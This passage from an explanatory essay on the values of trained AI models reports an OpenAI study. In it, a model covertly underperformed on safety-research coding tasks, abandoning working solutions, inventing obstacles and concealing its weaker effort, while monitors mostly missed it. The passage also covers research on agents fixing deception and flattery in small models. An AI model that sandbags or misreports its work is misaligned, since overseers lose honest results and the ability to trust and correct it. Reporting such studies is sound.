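
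### What the new minds value

The 1990s debate was between uploads, which would have a person's character, and designed AI, whose values engineers would specify. Trained AI fits neither description, because its dispositions come from an enormous amount of human writing and from whatever its later training happened to reward. Its makers find out what those dispositions are by testing.

OpenAI reported one such test in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026). Staff had noticed the company's GPT-6 Astra model abandoning solutions that worked and inventing obstacles. They gave it matched coding tasks, some presented as research on AI safety and others as research on making AI more capable. It completed about 10 percent of the graded items in the safety version and about 16 percent in the other. An earlier model had shown essentially no gap.

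The drop went along with ethical doubts from the model. Some safety research involves unpleasant work, such as teaching a model to evade its monitors, and OpenAI thought the model would arguably have been right to refuse many of these tasks openly. Instead, it did the work badly and didn't say so. This looks like the behavior of a resentful employee. It isn't the selfishness that den Otter predicted, and it fits poorly with Yudkowsky's altruism by default. The gap grew during the reward-based part of training, and OpenAI couldn't find the exact cause.

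Makers can correct at least some faults. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (August 2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten failures in small open models, including deception and flattery. The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. But people had already defined these failures and could measure them. OpenAI's monitors had mostly missed the poor work on safety research, which was discovered because people noticed something odd.
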